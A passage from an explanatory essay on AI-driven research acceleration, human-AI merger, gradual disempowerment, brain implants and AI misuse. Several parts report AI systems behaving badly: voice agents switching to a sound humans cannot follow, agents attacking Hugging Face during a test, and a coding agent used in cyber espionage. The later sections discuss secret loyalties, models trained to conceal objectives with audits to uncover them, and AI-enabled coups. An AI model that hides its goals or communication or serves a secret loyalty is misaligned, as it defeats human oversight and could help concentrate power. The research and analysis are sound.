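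The comparison fits parts of AI research, such as speeding up code, where a test takes minutes. It is weaker for choosing the design of a large new model, since the only conclusive check may be a training run that lasts months. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

### What AI researchers expect

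Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop from a coding assistant into an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

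These numbers do not represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others by asking participants for recommendations. People who dismiss the subject had less reason to spend an hour discussing it. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. Someone could expect that and still doubt that the growth rate would keep rising.

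Forecasts from the same month were more cautious. In a METR pilot study, the median expert saw a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines more chips with better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who are amateurs with professional-level forecasting skill, put it at 8%. People can consistently rank automated research among the worst risks and think a large acceleration within four years is unlikely.

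The interviews also suggest why outsiders may have trouble measuring the feedback loop. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. One reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors, and another was that chips serving customers can't run research. If they are right, public models will become a worse guide to the pace of research when that pace is most important.

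### A sceptical paper, one year on

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, argued that nobody had observed the process Good described sixty years earlier. According to the paper, every self-improvement experiment had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. Human researchers had conceived and built every major new design, and progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration.

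The last claim has held up worst. METR dates an acceleration at Anthropic to late 2025, about when El Louadi finished writing, and even Garicano and Imas, who doubt that an explosion is coming, accept that AI progress has sped up. His description of research in which people control every stage is also less accurate now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. But his central point still holds, because people supervise that work and nobody has published a case of sustained, open-ended improvement without them.

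Some of his evidence was poor from the start. He calculated his chart of "observed" progress from the growth in computing power, not from test results. His formula assumes a smooth relationship between computing and performance, so the chart could not have shown an acceleration due to better algorithms. He also showed annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion by 2025, while yearly gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The highest possible score is 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached it, whatever was happening to research.

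### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

The clearest evidence would come from a company whose staff and chips had stopped growing. The loop would be sustaining itself if each of the company's next several models still brought a larger gain than the last, or an equal gain in less time, but not if progress held steady or slowed. No leading company is likely to stop growing to test this, so researchers would have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from extra staff and computing and subtract it. METR attempted part of this for Anthropic when it ruled out faster growth in training compute.

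AI companies could also test the loop by running a randomised trial of each new model internally. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index, so on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Gains of that size per point over several releases, in finished research and not just in code, would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop, and gains that stayed near 5% or shrank as the models improved would be strong evidence against one, even if AI was writing all the code.

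## Whether humans would keep a working part in a merger

Suppose an AI agent takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. The check is a seventh of the total time. If better models cut the agent's hour to one minute, the check becomes ten of the eleven minutes, and a competitor that drops it can decide eleven times as fast and save a salary. A company that valued its human checkers could keep them for a while, but it would lose business to companies that didn't.

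This objection applies to any merger in which the machine part keeps improving and the human part doesn't. The human becomes the slow component, and whoever removes it gains a competitive advantage, even if nobody wants people gone. Having a person check the machine's work is worthwhile only if the mistakes this prevents would do more harm than the delay, and better models usually make fewer mistakes for a person to catch.

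Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, responding to a film about Kurzweil, compared merging with a fast-improving AI to hitching a lift from a speeding train, according to David Wood's *Future Technology*. Wood concludes that merger depends on a takeoff slow enough for people to stay in charge. A slow takeoff would help, but it wouldn't answer the objection, because the human check becomes the bottleneck whether the agent takes two years or twenty to get faster.

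### How fast people can communicate

Musk's case for implants depends on people thinking much faster than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one of about a thousand possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter that there are roughly that many different strings of letters a typist might produce in the next second.

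A fast typist conveys about 10 bits of information per second. Copying 120 words a minute, at an average of 5 characters a word, comes to 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess how a half-finished word will end. Differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, since they don't change the text.

Slow finger movements don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Before making any moves, a record holder studied the cube for roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards took in 17.7 bits per second.

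Other tasks give figures from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and the results depend on how the rate is measured. Zheng and Meister get 13 for listening to a lecture in English, while a study of speech in 17 languages found 39. Ten is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. But even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the terabits per second that Musk expects of an AI.

Existing brain-computer interfaces are mostly slower than the hands and voice they replace. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband for controlling a cursor, and Zheng and Meister give figures for two experimental implants. In 2024, Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for its first patient, Arbaugh.

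| Device or person | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers headband | Pointing at targets | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Handwriting implant | Writing English | 1.5 |
| Speech implant | Speaking English at 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Computer mouse | Pointing at targets | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Neuralink implant (Arbaugh) | Selecting squares on a grid | 8 |
| Fast typist | Copying English | 10 |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes a common way to score a grid test, which is to subtract the wrong selections from the correct ones and multiply by log2(N − 1), where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 36 squares, each net correct selection counts for about 5.1 bits. If the squares held letters and the patient spelled out English words, Zheng and Meister's method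 would count the same selection as about 1 bit. So Arbaugh's score of 8 doesn't mean he communicates almost as fast as a typist.

Musk expects much faster communication. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says the first patient reached twice the world record. (The transcript has "a bit per second", probably a mishearing of "eight bits".) He expected later implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

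### Whether an implant could raise the limit

The main criticism of the 10-bit figure is that it leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Paradromics, which makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even if the description covers only 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions for each and ten readings a second.

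This is a good reason to expect better control of robotic limbs, but it doesn't help much with keeping up with AI. Contributing to a decision requires expressing a judgement, and body position doesn't convey one. Paradromics accepts that the low figure for conscious thought undermines the idea of transcending human limits through an implant, although it has a commercial interest in that idea.

People may have a faster stream of thought that never reaches their hands or mouth. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats the size of any such stream as an open question, since every existing measurement comes from people using their bodies. He expects better decoding to bring real gains at first and strongly diminishing returns later. A speech implant, for example, has to separate the words a patient wants to say from words the patient is reading silently or has decided to keep private.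 More electrodes could detect more of both kinds, but the patient would still have to choose among them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more pessimistic. He told *Scientific American* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit on conscious thought.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted the value of brain implants for healthy people. Brain surgery risks infection and bleeding, and he thought devices outside the body could provide most of the benefits. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large area devoted to interpreting them. Since the slow step is working out what information means, a faster connection would add little. He also doubted that people could send each other thoughts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas.

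Kurzweil's proposal partly avoids this objection because his cloud-connected neocortex would help with interpretation as well as transmission. But then the machine would do the additional thinking. If the artificial part of a mind did 99.9% of the thinking, someone would still have to explain what the biological part added and why a competitor should spend resources on it.

A contribution can still matter at a low information rate. A president who approves or rejects a treaty supplies a single bit, which may matter more than everything the president's staff typed that year. At 10 bits per second, a person could in principle steer a very powerful machine. The difficulty is knowing which way to steer, because a person who can't follow the reasons for a proposal adds little by approving it.

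### The rise and fall of chess teams

Chess is the clearest record of how a human-machine partnership changes as the machine improves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov helped start a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer during the game.

In chess, people were still useful eight years after a machine had beaten the best human player. A 2005 online tournament was open to any combination of people and computers, and Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers at once. They knew less about chess than their opponents but made up for it with their skill at getting their programs to examine the right positions deeply.

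The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a similar tournament in 2014, teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42. Without the number of games each side played, those totals are weak evidence that the teams had an advantage. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none. The economist Alex Tabarrok declared that the age of the centaur was over.

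Tabarrok was extrapolating, since AlphaZero had beaten another program, not a human-computer team. But results from correspondence chess support him. Players have days to think about each move and may use programs. Top-level games now almost always end in draws, so there is little sign of what the human adds.

Most work is less suited to machines than chess, which has fixed rules, an undisputed result and unlimited opportunities to practise. The length of the partnership in chess is therefore a poor guide to how long one might last in medicine or law. The way people lost their role may be a better guide. They first went from coming up with moves to choosing among moves that programs suggested, and then the programs became better at choosing too. Good had expected something similar in 1965, when he noted that much of what looks like imagination in chess can become routine.

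### Human-AI teams outside chess

Researchers can test whether people add anything by comparing a person, an AI system and the two together on the same task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 such experiments. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

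Whether people and AI did better as a team depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Apparently, people who were better than the AI at the task could tell when to ignore it, while people who were worse overruled it at the wrong times. Teams also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, but few of the experiments involved creative work.

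The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly tested AI systems much weaker than those of 2026. That isn't reassuring for human-AI teams, because better AI moves more tasks from the first kind to the second.

Newer medical studies show a similar problem. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. That last comparison was imprecise, so the doctors may have raised or lowered GPT-4's score by several points.

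People without medical training did much worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Given a full written description of a case, the AI models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since a real patient has no written summary to paste in. But it shows that a capable model can be much less useful when a person has to describe the problem and interpret the answer.

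AI research still provides evidence that humans would keep a working part. OpenAI's agents often needed human help with longer tasks, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but not produce results that the original researchers accepted. People contribute most where good judgement is hard to define and nobody can quickly check the answer. Developers are trying to automate that judgement too, so the division of labour seen with current models may not last.

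To keep a working part, a person also has to be able to follow what the machines are doing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents were talking in English. Once each had confirmed that the other was an AI, they switched to a modem-like sound that no human listener could understand. Outside a demonstration, too, agents have little reason to communicate at a human pace when no human needs to listen. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that people find it harder to audit systems that don't reason in language.

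### What mitochondria kept and lost

Evans and colleagues compare the hybrid society to earlier evolutionary transitions, so what happened to the partners in those transitions matters. The bacteria that became mitochondria have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but they lost nearly all their independence. Free-living bacteria of the same broad group often have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37 left, and only 13 of those code for proteins. Some of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and others disappeared because the cell no longer needed them.

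At least one organism has lost its mitochondria. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues, 2016) describes a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. Its ancestors had mitochondria, but it gets its energy in other ways. The one essential job left for mitochondria was making the small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The organism's ancestors picked up bacterial genes that did this job instead, and the mitochondria were lost.

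The analogy is limited because bacteria couldn't foresee what would happen to them, negotiate terms or go to court. It is also unclear which partner people would resemble, though at present they are more like the nucleus, since they own the machines and write the laws. Still, the biology shows that a partner can survive inside a merger for a very long time while losing control of it, and that its place is secure only as long as it provides something the others can't get elsewhere.

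### Societies that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI replaces that work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

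About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn money by working. If AI did the work, wages would no longer pay for most of that spending, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe.

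States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that countries that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they don't need to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. It would have even less to fear from its citizens if machines also did the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse an order.

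Culture has depended on people too, since a belief that destroyed everyone who held it would soon have nobody to pass it on. If AI systems wrote ideas and spread them to one another, such a belief could keep spreading without people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI and gave the money to everyone, people would become dependent on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics, so losing power in one area makes it harder to keep power in another.

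The argument may put too much weight on usefulness. Norway discovered oil after it had become a stable democracy, and it remains one. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people and on those too disabled to work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people live among workers and taxpayers who expect to be old or ill themselves one day. No society has had to support a population in which almost nobody was needed, so these examples can't show that people would be safe if that happened.

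*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at a substantial part of the work, employers and governments would continue to need them. Most of the argument for these scenarios would then fail, although people might still lose some influence.

### Owners, citizens and enhanced people

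Defenders of merger can best answer the charge that people would be a slow component by saying that people don't need to keep up, because their role is to set the goals. Someone who benefits from a system doesn't have to take part in every decision. A retired teacher, for example, doesn't slow her pension fund down by being unable to follow its trades.

But paying human beneficiaries leaves a company less to reinvest, even if they don't slow its work. Suppose two automated companies both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other pays 3 percentage points to its human owners. After 50 years, the first has grown about 117-fold and the second about 29-fold. The second company's owners are much richer than they were, but they control a smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which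 people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Legal rights could prevent the worse outcome. Property law protects even slow and unproductive owners, and Hanson argued in 2008 that AIs would want to preserve it for their own benefit. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists although it began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages. The example also partly supports Hanson, since many aristocratic families kept their land and stayed rich for generations. It suggests that property rights are better at preserving owners' comfort than their power.

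Human involvement also gives decisions legitimacy. A defendant may accept a verdict from twelve citizens but reject the same verdict from a machine. Chess fans still prefer to watch human champions, even though a program on a phone would beat them. These roles can last however good machines become, because being human is part of the job. In politics, however, legitimacy matters most when a government needs people to obey willingly, so a government with automated enforcement would need less legitimacy.

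Evans and colleagues say that people will remain in the loop because human-AI institutions will contain both. But in their courtroom example, the role matters regardless of who fills it. On that principle, AIs could fill every role if they did the jobs better. Guaranteeing people a place requires reserving some roles for them by law and accepting slower work.

Finally, people could change themselves. The evidence on implants does not suggest that they would close the gap, but an upload could run on faster hardware as it became available. Hanson explored this possibility in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which uploaded people form an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in. Competition fills that world with mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Human minds still have work in this future, but most people alive today would not be among them.

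### What would settle the matter

For implants, researchers would have to test healthy volunteers on the same task with an implant and with a keyboard, mouse or microphone. The test should measure how much of the result comes from the person, since next-word prediction can raise typing speed without the user thinking any faster. If communication rates kept rising well beyond 50 bits per second as engineers added electrodes, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit. If rates levelled off near the speed of speech, faster implants wouldn't let people keep pace with AI.

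Researchers could compare people, AI and teams of both again with each new model, using experts trained to work with it. They would need to include long projects with no simple answer, where people still seem to contribute most. If the human contribution stayed the same size through several generations of models, that would be good evidence for a lasting partnership. Companies could run the same test by removing human checks from a random sample of low-risk decisions and comparing the errors with the time saved.

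For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much work people had handed over, but not whether they had lost control, because an owner who delegates a decision may still be able to reverse it. A more informative measure would be how often people overrule AI systems on important matters, and whether the systems' owners then comply. The hardest test for the theory of gradual disempowerment would be a country where wages had become a small part of national income. If its citizens could still vote out the government and raise taxes on AI companies ten years later, they would have kept their power even though their work was no longer needed.

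## Misuse and concentrated power

Even if a merger left people with plenty of useful work, some could still use the machines to harm the rest. Critics of both visions complain that advocates write about what "humanity" or "intelligence" will do, as if everyone had the same interests and the same access to the machines, and say too little about particular governments, companies and criminals. This complaint applies more to some of the main texts than to others.

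### What the main texts say

Good did not discuss in 1965 who would own the ultraintelligent machine. He wanted it to be docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control, but he never said who "us" was. A general might consider this condition met even if the machine told only him how to control it.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. He also foresaw that robots designed by the main machines would cause unemployment.

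Good therefore did consider politics, but he worried about machines fighting each other rather than about a government using its machine against its own citizens. A single machine would concentrate power as much as possible. Good joked that people would follow the machines' political advice if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", but whoever controlled such a box could put their own advice in it.

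Altman came closer to the problem of concentrated power in 2017 than his critics allow. He wrote that phones and social media feeds control how people act and feel, and that the algorithms behind them pursue whatever "their creators tell them to optimize for". He compared capturing people's attention this way to a sugar epidemic. But he didn't ask who would own the connection between people and machines after they merged, and he called for worldwide coordination without saying what governments should agree on.

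Altman had considered this problem elsewhere. His blog posts *Machine Intelligence* (2015) include a section headed "The need for regulation", and OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But in arguing for a merger that would put everyone on one team, he never explained who would own the technology.

The charge is least fair to Evans and colleagues on misuse. They suggest that a labour department could use AI to audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and that a court could use it to check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They warn that a financial regulator using spreadsheets would be unable to keep up with AI-assisted trading platforms that collude.

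However, they do not discuss ownership. A labour department would probably have to rent its auditor from one of the few companies able to build one, and that might be the company it wanted to audit. All three list an affiliation with Google, which makes the omission more noticeable, though it is no reason to reject their argument.

Kurzweil wrote the most about misuse. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on dangers, including engineered viruses, self-copying nanotechnology and hostile AI. He also answered the worry that only the rich would benefit, arguing that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable, then become cheap and work well. His example was AIDS drugs, which once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year and fell to about a hundred dollars in some poor countries.

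That example supports him less than he thought, because prices fell so far only after generic manufacturers, campaigners and governments put pressure on the patent holders. A low price also doesn't give customers any say over a service's terms, and someone whose mind ran partly in the cloud would care a great deal about who could change them.

### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's answer

Much of Kurzweil's chapter replies to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a prediction that even if people kept control of intelligent machines, the large systems would belong to "a tiny elite" that no longer needed anyone else's work. Joy found on the next page that the prediction came from Theodore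 Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy's main fear was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put destruction comparable to that of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals with only the necessary knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large-scale activities. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, the products of the new technologies might also copy themselves.

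He considered building defences but rejected them. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. He admitted that inspectors would find commercial technologies much harder to check, and that people would lose some privacy.

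The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. He also thought the breakthrough needed for nanotechnology to build things atom by atom would quite likely come within 20 years, but it did not.

Kurzweil answered that a broad ban would deny people cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted bans on specific dangers and wanted governments to spend heavily on defences. He argued that defence can work because defenders had kept computer viruses, which also copy themselves, to a nuisance. When critics objected that computer viruses don't kill anyone, he replied that this was why people released so many and defended against them so casually.

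But defending against a biological virus takes longer than sending out a software update. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Most of that time went into testing and manufacturing. Kurzweil himself pointed out that an attacker does not need to run clinical trials.

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than their debate suggests. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in *The New York Times* objecting to the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Their objection was compatible with both Kurzweil's acceptance of narrow bans and Joy's case for relinquishment.

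### Lanier and Torres

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, rejected the whole outlook that Joy and Kurzweil were arguing about. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", roughly the belief that people are best understood as information-processing systems. He doubted that faster chips would lead to superintelligence, because software was unreliable. He worried more about what cybernetic totalism would do to people. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he gave the example of people lowering their standards to make a search engine seem clever.

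In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Jaron Lanier argued that talk of machines surpassing humanity hides a transfer of income from some people to others. A translation program, for example, relies on documents that many people have translated, but the program's owner gets paid and the translators don't. Lanier proposed paying people whenever a system used their data.

He was too sceptical about software, since programs now do many things he thought were far off. The point about ownership holds up better, at least for models that learn from human writing. It applies less well to AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

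The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks advocates of merger who would own the computers running digital minds and who would be allowed to join. The ownership question is particularly hard for uploading, because an uploaded person would have no body to go back to if the owner stopped paying for electricity. A dishonest owner could also copy or edit them.

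Torres predicts that the rich will merge with machines and leave everyone else behind, citing as evidence that technology billionaires live in gated communities, own bunkers and want to go to Mars. This shows that they want to live apart from other people, but they also make their money by selling to the public. Torres puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, which suggests that companies would rather rent out the technology for merging than keep it for themselves, although the renters would still have little power over the owners.

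Torres also argues that everyday dependence on AI is part of the merger. If chatbots suddenly disappeared, students who rely on them might experience the loss as something like reversible brain damage. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how many had done so, because many students could have been thinking of the same classmate.

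Altman's "best-case scenario" was a merge in which everyone cares about everyone else. It is fair to object that he gave no reason to expect this, but the essay ends by claiming that most people in his scenario would be enslaved and then eliminated, and he wrote nothing like that.

### Evidence on misuse

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse can begin with an AI system that works exactly as intended, and that the system may need little independence to cause severe harm. They also stress that evidence of a serious harm is not evidence of extinction, since extinction would require many later safeguards to fail too.

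The clearest real cases of misuse are cyber attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, describes a larger operation. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used the same agent against about thirty targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of important decisions in each campaign. The agent also produced false information, including login details that didn't work.

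Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check the percentages. The cases also establish that attackers use AI but not how many attacks happen because of it, since a skilled group might have broken into the same targets with ordinary tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, without a criminal directing them, so that incident is better evidence of capability than of misuse.

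Defenders use the same abilities. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Their automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and they found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that criminals and state-backed attackers are using general-purpose AI, but that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

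In biology, the main question is whether AI lets a beginner do what previously required an expert. Two studies from 2026 had different results because they tested different things.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on biology tasks done on a computer. Some could use AI models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of those with AI said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

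In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with or without AI models. Over several weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that resembled steps in virus research. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet.

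The laboratory result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, since good advice did not turn beginners into competent technicians. But so few people finished in either group that the study could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Newer models may help more, and neither study measured how much AI would help someone with laboratory training, who is probably more dangerous than a beginner.

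### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Joy worried about what a few people could destroy, but a few people might also use AI to rule. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Every government depends on soldiers, police, engineers and clerks, and any of them can refuse an order, leak a plan or work slowly. Replacing them with AI would remove that obstacle to seizing power. Such a takeover would be deliberate, unlike the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

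In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company could staff an institution with AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would appear to serve everyone until the person they were loyal to gave an order. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and persuasion.

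An intelligence explosion would make all of this easier. A company with a lead of only a few months might become far more capable than its rivals, and a few executives would control its systems. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could also pass on a secret loyalty without further human help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. They argue that, contrary to a common view, solving alignment does not guarantee a good outcome. If an aligned system is one that does whatever its owner wants, it will also obey an owner who is plotting to seize power.

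Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning and on experiments with parts of the plan. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the goal. The three teams that could study the model's workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Auditors with full access may therefore catch a secret loyalty, although a skilled plotter would try harder to hide one than the researchers did.

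Sceptics can point out that armies still consist mostly of people, and that AI can't yet patrol a city. Conspirators inside an AI company would have to deceive their colleagues, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own. These protections are real, but they weaken each time an army automates another job or a company limits its best model to fewer staff.

### What an implant adds

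A brain implant would give its supplier a more intimate kind of power, because it may pick up thoughts the user did not mean to share. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had electrodes in their brains. They decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. They could also sometimes detect numbers as a participant silently counted, although nobody had asked the participant to communicate them. As a safeguard, they showed that a decoder could stay off until the user thought of a password.

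Companies may have little reason to add such a lock. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, reviewed the policies of 30 companies selling brain-reading headsets and similar products to consumers, and found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Headsets reveal far less than implants, so a company that sold implants on the same terms would learn much more.

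Employers are another source of pressure. Some mining and trucking companies already have workers wear a band that measures electrical activity in the brain and warns of tiredness. The bands can save lives, but they also give managers a record of workers' brain activity. If implants ever made healthy people more productive, an employer could pressure workers to have surgery without ordering it, by promoting those who had implants. That pressure is still hypothetical, since nobody has shown such a gain in productivity.

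Dependence on a single supplier has already hurt patients. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. It changed her life so much that she came to feel it was part of her. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) ask whether removing it violated her rights. Another company, Second Sight, stopped supporting its artificial retinas after more than 350 people had received them. Patients can't easily switch suppliers, because changing the supplier of a brain implant takes another operation.

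Devices that write to the brain would add another risk. Fahim, in *When artificial intelligence meets human stupidity*, imagines a machine that prefers a different answer from its user's and suppresses the brain activity behind the user's choice. She also warns that someone could hack, control or shut down a merged system. No current implant can change a decision so precisely, but implants that stimulate the brain to treat Parkinson's disease occasionally make patients impulsive as an unintended effect, and some start gambling.

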